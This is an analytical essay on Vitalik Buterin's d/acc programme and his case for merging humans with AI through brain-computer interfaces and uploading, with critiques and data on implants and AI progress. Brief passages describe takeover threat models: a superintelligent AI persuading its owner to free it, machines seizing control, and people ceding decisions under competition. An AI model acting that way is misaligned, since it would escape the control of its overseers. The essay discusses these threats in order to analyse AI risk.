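# Brain-Computer Interfaces and Human-AI Merging in Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

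## What is d/acc, and why does it need a separate answer for superintelligence?

d/acc is a programme for choosing which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), proposed giving priority to technologies that protect people without concentrating power in anyone's hands. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single company runs), when he was 19, and has since written a good deal about how societies should govern technology.

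Two events in autumn 2023 form the background to the essay. In October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for faster technological progress driven by markets. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) presents Buterin's essay as a reply to it. In November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and explained its decision only after employees threatened to quit en masse. OpenAI's founders had intended the board to be a check on dangerous moves by the company. Buterin considered the result an "abject failure" because five unelected people made a major decision based on secret information.

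The essay also proposes a response to superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task. Buterin suggests that people merge with AI so closely that human and machine think and act as one decision-maker. This would start with brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a computer read signals from a brain, send signals to it, or both. It might end with uploading, which nobody can do yet and which means running a person's mind on a computer instead of a biological brain. It is not obvious why a programme of defensive technology needs this proposal.

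### Direction as well as speed

Buterin agrees with Andreessen about a great deal. Life expectancy rose so much over the twentieth century that both world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he thinks delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. He also has sympathy for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. But he disagrees with e/acc about whether progress needs deliberate direction. New technology often fixes problems that earlier technology caused, but in his examples people had set out to find the fix. The ozone layer began to recover after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of engineering work and government-funded research motivated by concern about the climate. He argues that the pursuit of profit alone would not have pushed technology in these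 directions.

Buterin mostly leaves open how to change what is profitable. The scientist Michael Nielsen pressed him on this two days later in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). Nielsen pointed out that safety is a public good and that markets undersupply public goods; the makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. An appeal to developers' values may not be enough to offset this undersupply.

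The "d" in d/acc has four meanings. "Defensive" and "differential" refer to speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an idea Buterin takes from effective altruists, who had called it differential technology development. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that this protection must not depend on giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, a follow-up published a year later, Buterin (2025) argues that defence, decentralization and acceleration are all needed. Without defence, a decentralized world is easy to attack, and sooner or later somebody will pose as its protector and stay in charge permanently. If defence is centrally controlled, the centre becomes a source of danger. If a society gives up on acceleration, whoever cheats and keeps advancing will get ahead.

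The argument rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to protect. Buterin claims that easy defence saves lives and also makes freer government possible. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains have made invasion hard, the cantons hold much of the power, and referendums settle major decisions. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, which was open to any army on horseback. He also cites the highland peoples of Southeast Asia and some island states. These examples are suggestive at best, because he leaves out the mountainous countries that turned out badly.

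A better argument comes from Buterin's experience with group decisions. He once advised Gitcoin Grants, which uses donors' contributions to decide how to divide a shared pool of money among public goods. After a dispute over funding for Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are good at rewarding and bad at punishing, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave punishment to a small board. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. For instance, a society that can make a vaccine quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

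Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields, though he admits that some inventions will be hard to classify. Two of the fields concern the physical world. On the large scale, he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail than about missile shields. One example is the Starlink satellite links that kept Ukraine online during the war. On the biological scale, he wants air filtering, early detection and open-source vaccines, so that a pandemic dies out without mandates.

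The other two fields concern information, and he separates them by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they agree easily, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. His favourite tool there is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. Protection against misleading posts falls under info defence, because people dispute what is misleading. His example is Community Notes, a fact-checking feature of X (formerly Twitter), whose algorithm selects corrections approved by users across the political spectrum rather than those with the most votes.

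### Three futures to avoid

Buterin sees AI as more like the rise of a new species than like another risky invention, and he wants to avoid three outcomes.

One risk is extinction. Gathering resources and protecting itself would help a superintelligent AI achieve almost any goal, and humans both occupy resources and pose a threat to it. The remedy would be alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour and goals fit what people intend and value. Buterin worries that nobody knows how to do this in a way that will still work in the first unexpected situation. He calls the argument speculative, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. In 2023 he estimated the chance of a terrible outcome at about 10%, which he lowered to 8 or 9% in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

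Another risk is concentrated power that people cannot escape. Old empires had limited control because officials could not watch everyone and distant provinces had some practical freedom. With AI, a government no longer needs enough officials to watch everyone. Buterin reasons that if 500 employees can serve a hundred million ChatGPT customers, then 500 people, or a board of five, might be able to control a country. In the interview, he said that Russian authorities already let a protest run its course, then use facial recognition to identify the participants and knock on their doors weeks later. A regime that also had a robot army might never fall, because robots might not refuse orders as human soldiers can.

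In the remaining future, people survive but lose their agency, meaning their power to make decisions that affect what happens. Buterin asked people which fictional world with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, and the most common answer was the Culture from Iain Banks's novels. Humans in the Culture live long, comfortable lives, but AIs called Minds run everything, so Buterin compares the humans to pets.

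d/acc was never going to cover all of this, and Buterin says so: after his tour of defensive technologies he calls superintelligent AI the "big elephant in the room". The four fields do bear on part of the danger. Clean air and fast vaccines would blunt an engineered plague whoever released it, and cryptography makes surveillance harder. But they are barriers built by humans, and a superintelligent opponent could look for gaps far faster than humans could close them. Loss of agency is a worse fit still, because it need not involve an attack at all. People could be perfectly safe behind their defences and have nothing left to decide.

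Time is another difficulty. The objection Buterin found most compelling in the year after the essay came from AI safety researchers, who said d/acc suits a world with fifty years to prepare, whereas strong AI might be three years off and superintelligence three years after that. In the 2025 follow-up, he accepted that slowing AI down might be necessary. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, an emergency capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Such a cut would buy time, and he had earlier told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to buy time also has to say what it is for.

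### One trusted organisation

Many people who worry about AI would have a single careful body build superintelligent AI. Buterin discusses one such proposal, a multinational consortium called MAGIC that would do this on behalf of everyone. He also discusses the "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that makes the world permanently safer and then stops. He sees the appeal of a single project, which would have no competitors to race against and could be shut down with a kill switch if necessary.

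Buterin's main practical objection to letting one group monopolise advanced AI is that people do not trust any particular body with that power. In November 2023 he ran polls on three platforms, with three candidates for monopolist, covering corporations, governments and multinational bodies. He asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. A majority preferred the delay in all nine cases, and by at least two to one in seven.

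The polls are decent evidence about the people Buterin talks to, but little evidence about the general public. Nielsen objects that Buterin's followers tend to like decentralized alternatives to state-run currency, so they naturally vote against central control. Buterin concedes that each poll was small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. They do so less than he supposes, because asking such an audience on three platforms repeats the same bias three times.

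The case against a single organisation doesn't depend on them. In the interview, he made the case by imagining that the world had to pick a major government at random and let it take over everything. Many people who would trust their own government would refuse that gamble, and for most of humanity, any AI monopoly would belong to someone else's government or company.

Buterin has since used the argument against AI companies that present themselves as responsible. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a campaign urging worried employees of AI companies to quit and speak out. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls "plan C", in which the more conscientious companies race ahead, build dangerous AI with as long a lead as they can get, and use that lead to make it safe. Buterin sees little practical difference between this and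 an openly nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further argument that if several laboratories follow plan C, each threatens the others' leads and the plan becomes an arms race. Alexander still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, while disagreeing with him about most of the rest.

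### Many AIs in balance

Opponents of an AI monopoly usually prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, with many AIs of similar strength so that none dominates. He finds this much healthier by the standards of ordinary political theory, but doubts that it would last.

Part of Buterin's doubt comes from Ethereum, whose community tries to stop any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of Prysm, the leading program, fell from above 70% to under 45% because people coordinated to reduce it. Buterin points out that many markets left alone become monopolies. Once AIs are stronger than humans, nobody would be able to coordinate in this way.

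The rest of the doubt is about growth. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay fixed. If they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead gets bigger. Suppose AI A starts with a capability of 1.1 and AI B with 1. If both double every year, after five years A is at 35.2 and B at 32, so A is still 10% ahead. Now suppose the AIs improve themselves, so the more capable one grows at a higher percentage rate. For simplicity, let each AI's yearly growth rate equal its capability at the start of the year, so an AI at 1 grows by 100% and an AI at 2 by 200%.

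| Year | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 7.65 | 6 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 66.1 | 42 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 4,436 | 1,806 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 19.7 million | 3.3 million | 6.03 |

For three years the two look like near equals, but by the fifth year A is six times as strong. In Buterin's worst case, one AI suddenly discovers a major improvement, perhaps an algorithm or a way to multiply its computing power by a hundred, and uses it to find the next improvements before anyone else can.

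The numbers in the table are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that an AI keeps most of the benefit of its own improvements. The ratio between A and B changes only when their growth rates differ. If discoveries leaked quickly from one laboratory to another, both rates could rise together, and A would still be 10% ahead at the end, even if growth were far faster than exponential.

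In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks a world of many comparable AIs is more likely, citing sublinear returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors. If returns are sublinear, the result in the table would reverse, because the leader would grow at a lower percentage rate than the follower and the gap would close. Narrow gaps are less reassuring, because A needed a lead of only 10%. Nielsen agrees with Buterin on this point, arguing that information businesses often end with one winner taking nearly everything.

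By November 2026 Buterin had moved somewhat toward the polytheists. According to EconoTimes, he now wants to spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organisation holds a decisive advantage, and he has some sympathy for laboratories that publish their models for anyone to run. That might keep any one company or government from ruling the rest, but it does not give humans a share of the AIs' power. He wrote in 2023 that even a stable polytheistic world would leave people as pets, and merging is his attempt to avoid that.

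## Why does Buterin propose merging with AI?

Buterin expects superintelligence to end up running the world, and he wants people to be part of it. He made the proposal near the end of the 2023 essay, under the heading "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", and defended it the following year in the interview with 80,000 Hours. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI, unless a world government is strong enough to stop everyone who tries.
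2. People who use tools by hand cannot keep up with such an AI.
3. Where there is competition, groups that leave decisions to machines beat groups that insist on human control.
4. So if superintelligence is entirely separate from people, people lose their say over the future.
5. People ought to keep that say.
6. So the superintelligence should be at least partly human.

### How people become pets

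The first premise covers small groups as well as large companies. To prevent superintelligence permanently, a government would have to find everyone in the world experimenting with a laptop and a few graphics chips. Buterin does not want a government that can do this. He also told 80,000 Hours that no delay can last forever, because even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence. The premise sets no date, so it would hold even if governments delayed superintelligence by fifty years. This makes it easier to accept, but it also means the premise is not a reason to hurry.

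The second premise is about speed. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. If its owner spent an eight-hour working day considering a plan, the AI would have had the equivalent of eleven months to think about it. The owner could still approve or reject the plan, but could hardly follow the AI's reasoning.

Competition then gives people a motive to stop approving or rejecting the AI's decisions. A person is less intelligent than a superintelligence and has less information, so human orders tend to make its decisions worse. A company or country that stops interfering will do better than one that doesn't. Each group therefore gives up control willingly, without being conquered, to avoid losing to the others.

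Buterin adds that the machines might take control for themselves. He asks readers to imagine that they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, and whether they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free if they had a long time to talk. He says he has not run the experiment, but his instinctive answer is a strong yes.

The analogy illustrates well how little legal authority is worth against a much more capable mind. But it assumes that the slave wants to be free, and an AI might not want that if its developers had trained it well. The argument from competition matters more because it applies even to a perfectly obedient AI, whose owner would still have a reason to stop interfering.

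Nielsen found this argument plausible but thought it applied less widely than Buterin supposed. He gave the counterexample of chess, which is very competitive and which computers play far better than any human. People still run the game, however, and show no sign of losing the world championship to a machine.

Chess is a special case, though, because its rules forbid players to consult a computer, whereas companies are free to let an AI set their prices. Spectators also want to watch people play, while few customers care who planned a delivery route. Nielsen's example does show that people can keep an activity for themselves if everyone accepts a rule against using machines. To protect human control of business and war in the same way, rival countries would all have to accept such a rule and somebody would have to enforce it, which comes close to the world government of the first premise.

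### The stages of merging

Buterin thinks of merging as a gradual process, which he described in most detail to the podcast host Sina (2024) in *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world*. He places brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) on a spectrum of technologies ordered by how quickly information passes back and forth between the computer and the brain. An AI agent that works alone for hours is at the slow end. A chatbot that takes thirty seconds to answer is faster, and photo-editing software that responds to a mouse within a few hundred milliseconds is faster still. Buterin also includes eye tracking, because people move their eyes faster and less consciously than their fingers.

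The process therefore starts with ordinary software that keeps a person closely involved. Buterin's example is drawing with the AI image generators of early 2024. One prompt could produce a dazzling image, but a picture for a particular purpose took ten or twenty rounds of corrections, such as making a cat 50% larger or removing its fifth leg. He hopes for a long period in which people use tools like these and still contribute "the largest share of the output". He fears that people will instead only write prompts, until AIs start writing those too.

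Some later tools have gone in the direction Buterin feared. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Anthropic's AI, Claude, to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue. The friend had never speedrun the game, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting.

The next stage is BCIs, which, according to the essay, could cut the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to find facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Buterin told Sina that the best devices of the time let a trained user type about 60 words a minute, roughly half the speed of a fairly expert typist. He hopes people will eventually be able to multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, or recall a town's population as easily as they remember which country they come from. He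 expects the connection to begin with language and gradually become more like thought.

A faster connection would not make the brain faster. The later stages address this, one of them by improving the brain through biology. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his essay explicitly supported methods such as genetic engineering to raise human intelligence.

The last stage is uploading, which would bring the biological and electronic routes together. Only an uploaded mind could plausibly match a machine's speed, because it would run on the same kind of hardware. Buterin imagines beings who think a million times faster than people do now but still remember being born in a particular city in 1991.

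He sees other benefits in uploading. If a bomb destroyed the computer running someone's mind, the person could restart from a backup somewhere else. Uploaded people could also travel to the stars. Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send a tiny probe to Alpha Centauri, involves accelerating it at about 10,000 times the force of gravity, which would crush a human body but not a computer. The safety benefit assumes that a restored copy is the same person as the one who died, which philosophers have long debated.

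Buterin believes that if some superintelligence is going to run the world, it should be a human one. He is much less sure how to get there. In the essay, he introduces merging as an option he had heard about "more recently" and admits that the later stages "get weird". In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he could be "totally wrong" about the path to human superintelligence and that people should probably explore about ten paths at the same time.

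### Alignment and politics

Two further arguments for merging do not depend on what happens once superintelligence exists.

One reason is that merging may be a safer route to alignment. When checking each step with an AI is slow and tiring, people are tempted to give it a broad goal, such as raising a company's profits, and let it work out the plan. The plan may then include something they would never have approved. With a BCI, a person could see each step and respond almost at once. Buterin argues that this would reduce the incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so the chance that it does something wholly contrary to human values on its own.

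Buterin's other argument is political. In 2023, he thought the AI safety movement's main message to developers was "you should just stop". They could work on alignment instead, but there was little money in it. Meanwhile, e/acc told them they were already heroes. Merging would give them something profitable to build. Even if it never led to human superintelligence, he told 80,000 Hours, developers working on it would be less likely to cause harm than those racing to build a "silicon god".

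He also hopes that a large BCI industry would become a political force. People who work on AI are reluctant to see their own work as evil, but they readily believe that someone else's kind of AI is. OpenAI's founders, for instance, did not want Google to control the future of AI. If investors put billions of dollars into BCIs, many people would have a reason to say that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind.

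Nielsen called the point about giving developers something to do "pretty compelling", but doubted it was compelling enough. OpenAI's example suggests a further problem, since the company's flattering story about itself did little to restrain it. Buterin himself complains that it became closed and did not put safety first. BCI companies might also be reluctant to oppose the AI industry. Buterin expects their devices to include AI models, and the companies would want the best ones available.

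Buterin says that when he publishes a post recommending something to the Ethereum community, people change perhaps 10% of what they do and describe the unchanged 90% as part of his vision. An AI company could similarly call its next chatbot a step towards merging without changing much about what it builds.

### Is agency worth keeping?

The case for merging also depends on the claim that people should keep a say over the future. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, was not convinced of this. He had enjoyed being a child without understanding what the adults were doing, because they created a safe place to play. He thought living like that again under the care of superintelligent AIs might be a little embarrassing, but he could imagine getting used to it and being happy.

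Buterin accepted that people differ, but he thought many would rather live a harsher life as a lion than a peaceful one as a sheep. He pointed to people who keep working after making ten million dollars or more. They could pay for surroundings that made them feel like kings, yet they want to do "bigger and better things". He thought this desire might be a fundamental part of being human.

Wiblin replied that ambitious people get most of the news coverage, and that many others are content with a quiet family life. This is a strong objection, because people who become very rich are often unusually driven, and we can't infer much about everyone else from their refusal to retire. Gavin Leech, in a critique of the Culture novels that Nielsen's notes reproduce, similarly guesses that only a few people need to be needed so badly that they would give up the comforts.

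Buterin's example helps explain why a convincing illusion of importance would not satisfy the driven minority, who want to have real effects on the world. Wiblin suggested that the argument might succeed even if only a minority felt this way, since they would be the ones to pursue merging. That is a stronger reason to let them try it than for everyone else to join them. Buterin agreed that it would be useful to know more about what people want, and added that their feelings might change if they faced the prospect of never having an impact again.

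Nielsen also doubts that people have as much agency to lose as Buterin assumes. Large organisations and economic systems already direct much of what people do. In Nielsen's view, a developer who builds advanced AI because China might otherwise do it first has already given up a lot of agency to something superhuman. This weakens the contrast between people's freedom today and a future as pets, but doesn't remove it, because people can still sometimes change the systems they live under, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer.

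Buterin gave Sina a different reason to prefer human superintelligence. He would rather see the universe filled with fast-thinking beings who remember being human than with robots that are not conscious, and he believes almost any philosophy would support this preference. The comparison favors the humans by assuming that the robots have no experiences. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that it is hard to judge whether an AI has experiences, because one that talks about its inner life may only be imitating the human writing it learned from.

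In November 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. Supporters compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Buterin's argument from competition gives a reason to doubt that this distinction would last, because a government could hand over one task after another until it had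 little left to decide.

In *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026) that he did not want rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Zhou rejects even a benevolent AI ruler, arguing that neither a person nor a society has a single will that an AI could carry out, so a permanent settlement would leave permanent losers. This is an argument for keeping agency, but not necessarily for merging, since Zhou also says that people should never give up control of their minds.

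OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Buterin wants to narrow the same gap by making people more capable. According to Mills, Elon Musk has also backed technology to amplify the human brain, although he expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors".

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the proposed alternatives to a handover either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is less doomed is not building superintelligent AI. If Buterin's first premise is right, that plan can work permanently only under the kind of world government Buterin wants to avoid.

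## Could merged humans keep up with AI, and would the technology arrive in time?

If competition rewards groups that stop interfering with their AIs, it may also reward groups that do without the human part of a merged mind. Merging would then only delay the outcome Buterin fears. It can prevent that outcome only if a person joined to an AI performs about as well as the AI would alone, and if the technology is ready before superintelligence is. Rob Wiblin doubted that either condition would be met when he interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours.

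### An aircraft built around a bird

Wiblin asked Buterin to imagine designing something to fly from New York to London as quickly as possible. Engineers could build a pure machine, or one that has a live bird do some of the work. A plane is so much more powerful than a bird that carrying the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expects the human brain to slow AI down in the same way, since it did not evolve to work with machines and cannot reprogram itself as an AI might. The pressure that drives companies and countries to adopt AI would then lead them to drop the human. People could prevent that only by banning pure AI and insisting on hybrids, which he thought would be very hard. The OpenAI researcher known as roon raised a similar objection in June 2026.

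Buterin replied that flight is much easier to specify than intelligence. Good programmers could treat designing a fast aircraft as a maths problem and make a lot of progress with almost no knowledge of society, but success in the wider world often goes to people who are good at politics. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people had to outmanoeuvre each other by deceiving, seeing through deception and even deceiving themselves. If Hanson is right, brains are well adapted to a kind of problem that is hard to specify for a computer.

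Later evidence gives this reply some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises how AI models performed on work that calls for judgement, in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI has improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can reward a model for getting it right. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So in late 2026 people could still contribute to work where success is hard to define. These tests did not measure political skill, though, and Buterin gives no reason why the human lead should last.

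Buterin also pointed out that developers train AI on terabytes of text and video made by people, so in a sense they are already building the aircraft around a bird. This reply is weaker because it shows only that AI needed human work to learn from. Engineers can learn from birds without putting one on board, and a company whose model has learned from millions of people's writing does not need any of those people present when the model sets a price.

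Buterin accepted that competition might later eliminate the human part, even if it was useful at first. His own worry comes from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploaded people. As Buterin describes it, the uploads who want to copy themselves do so until they take over the population, and competition leaves no slack for leisure. They end up living much like factory workers of the early nineteenth century. Each upload has to earn enough to pay for the computer that runs it, and Buterin fears that only minds that had become less and less conscious could do so. He said that if he lived in such a world, his first instinct might be to get on a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light.

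This worry weakens the case for merging more than the bird does. Buterin wants human superintelligence partly to avoid a universe of robots that have no experiences. If competition among uploads removes consciousness, merging would eventually produce much the same robots. To prevent that, somebody would have to enforce a limit on copying or competition everywhere, and that is the kind of power Buterin set out to avoid.

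### Where the time goes

The bird analogy leaves open how large the human handicap would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a decision takes two seconds of human thought, three seconds of delay at the interface (mostly reading and typing) and a tenth of a second of machine time. Then suppose a BCI cuts the interface delay to five milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Time per decision | Decisions per hour |
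|---|---|---|
| Person with keyboard and screen | 5.1 s | 706 |
| Person with BCI | 2.105 s | 1,710 |
| AI alone | 0.1 s | 36,000 |

The BCI makes the loop about 2.4 times faster, which would be a big advantage over rivals who still use keyboards. But the AI alone is about 21 times faster than the person with the BCI. A better BCI would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining time is human thought. Even if the BCI added no delay, a decision would take 2.1 seconds.

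The same numbers can be used to test Buterin's argument that BCIs would make AI safer by letting people follow each step. A company that uses BCIs to check every step runs at about 1/21 of the speed of a rival that checks none. If it checks only one step in 20, the average step takes 0.2 seconds, which is half the AI's full speed, but the AI takes the other 19 steps by itself. With a keyboard and screen, the company could check only one step in 50 at that speed. The BCI therefore allows two and a half times as much checking for the same loss of speed. This reduces the incentive to hand planning over to the AI, as Buterin claimed, but leaves most of it in place.

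The example is unfavourable to merging because it is based on the assumption that thinking speed decides who wins. That may be true of trading shares or defending a computer network, but if each decision starts a day-long chemistry experiment, a person can check every decision and lose almost no time. People can also save their attention for the most important steps, if they can identify those steps without relying on the AI.

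The later stages of merging would shorten the two seconds of thought. If better biology let someone think twice as fast, a decision with the BCI would take 1.105 seconds, still 11 times as long as the AI alone would take. An uploaded mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would need only two milliseconds to think and would decide in 0.107 seconds, 7% longer than the AI. But the AI's tenth of a second would probably shrink as AIs improved.

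Neither remedy looks quick. A commenter on the online post *We have to Upgrade* expects large gains in adults' abilities to be difficult, because much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect. As researchers working toward uploading learn how pieces of the brain work, someone might use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI before anyone could run a whole mind.

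### Bandwidth or thought?

All this assumes that a person needs the same two seconds however good the connection is. The commenter assumes this too, since he thinks the bottleneck is human thinking speed, not communication. Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, disagrees. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he says that he thinks much faster than he can talk, so language holds back both the brain and any computer attached to it. He would like people to send pictures straight from the visual cortex instead of describing them.

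Speech carries very little information. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 125,000 contains at most 17 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. At 56 words a minute, the speed of one recent implant, a person sends at most 16 bits a second, and in practice fewer, because English is predictable. At 150 words a minute, the speed of ordinary conversation, the maximum is about 42 bits a second. An electronic link could easily carry more than that.

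It is less clear that the brain has much more to send. McConaghy's host, Jim Rutt, observed that people can hold only about four to six items in working memory and that neurons fire at most about once a millisecond. A faster interface would not enlarge working memory. McConaghy's best case is sending pictures from the brain, because imagining a face is much quicker than describing one. There is less to gain from sending pictures to the brain, because the eyes already take in a picture at a glance.

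### What implants can do

The best results so far come from people who have lost the ability to speak clearly. One of them is Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an early report on his implant, describes 256 electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. When Harrell tries to speak, a computer decodes the signals, displays the words and reads them aloud in a voice designed to sound like his before the illness. On the second day of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 90.2% of words right. With more training data it reached 97.5%, and it was still that accurate more than eight months after surgery.

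*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Harrell's use of the implant without researchers present. He produced two million words over two years at 56 words a minute, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). In controlled tests the system got 99% of words right, and Harrell uses it to work full time. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first participant in its trial, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used a fully implanted device to speak in real time. She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

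These devices are a remarkable help to the people who have them, but they are weaker evidence about merging. Each result comes from one patient, and Harrell's 56 words a minute is no faster than the 60 or so that Buterin quoted in 2024. Accuracy has improved, and so has the ability to use the implant without a research team. The implant reads the attempt to speak, which comes at the end of a thought, so it replaces speaking but doesn't speed up thinking, and a healthy person would find it slower than talking.

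All of this is reading from the brain. Buterin's more ambitious examples, such as recalling a town's population that a computer has looked up, also require writing to it, which is a separate problem. Harrell's implant doesn't write to his brain, so he gets information back through his eyes and ears. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) forecasts that systems that both read and write will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade. But the devices it describes monitor brain activity and adjust it to treat disorders that have resisted other care, which is still far from putting a fact into someone's mind.

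### The pace of AI

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

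Words per minute and task lengths are different quantities, so comparing them can't show when one technology will overtake the other. But their rates of improvement differ starkly, and that contrast holds up in at least one check of METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at METR's rate they grow by that much in a little over four months.

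*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It compares extrapolations from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real work improved at METR's rate, a gap of that size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would give BCIs more time to develop. This evidence deserves weight because real work inside a company is closer than a benchmark to the competition that worries Buterin. However, AI progress would have to be much slower than the extrapolations suggest to leave time for uploading.

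In the 2024 interview, Wiblin thought that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and that BCIs would take longer. Buterin gave some weight to superintelligence arriving in five years, in fifty and in five hundred, and thought it sensible to do some work for each case. This is a fair defence of starting BCI research now, but in his five-year case merging comes too late unless somebody speeds up BCIs or slows down AI.

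### Speeding up the interface

McConaghy's proposal, bci/acc, is to speed up BCIs. In early 2024 he told Rutt that he expected superintelligence in three to ten years, or between 2027 and 2034. He compared the situation to a horse race that the human horse is losing. He thought uploading would come too late without a massive breakthrough, whereas BCIs had become largely an engineering problem.

McConaghy sees two routes to mass adoption. Elon Musk's company Neuralink starts with implants. It has to solve the engineering, then seek regulatory approval, then persuade healthy people to want surgery. McConaghy's alternative is to start with a product that millions of people would buy and that needs no surgery. His favourite candidates include silent messaging, where users write texts with eye tracking and scalp sensors and read the replies on smart glasses. Once people depended on such devices,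 they would want faster ones, and that demand would make implants acceptable.

Rutt was sceptical. He had bought Google's smart glasses years earlier and never found a use for them, and he thought a new device would have to be about five times better than taking out a phone. McConaghy agreed. He said he did not know which application would succeed, and hoped that dozens of companies would try. Having many companies try is a reasonable way to find a product, but it usually takes several generations of hardware. On McConaghy's route, people would then have to move on to implants, so ten years would be quick.

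In his slide deck *bci/acc*, McConaghy describes a merger that ends with the person moving entirely onto silicon. The silicon part of the mind starts out weaker than the brain because the connection is slow, but as bandwidth rises it catches up and then far surpasses the brain. He maintains that it is still the same person throughout, just as a bicycle or keyboard becomes part of whoever is using it. In Wiblin's analogy, the bird contributes less and less to the flight and finally gets off. Whether anything human remains depends on how much of the person's character and judgement the silicon part has taken on by then, and greater bandwidth does not guarantee that it will have taken on enough.

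### Slowing down AI

Buterin put more emphasis on buying time in *d/acc: one year later*, his 2025 follow-up, where he asked what rules he would support if superintelligence might be only five years away. He kept the same path to merging and listed virtual reality and electromyography, which reads electrical signals from muscles, alongside BCIs. He also noted that cheap imaging tools under development for medicine could be useful for BCIs.

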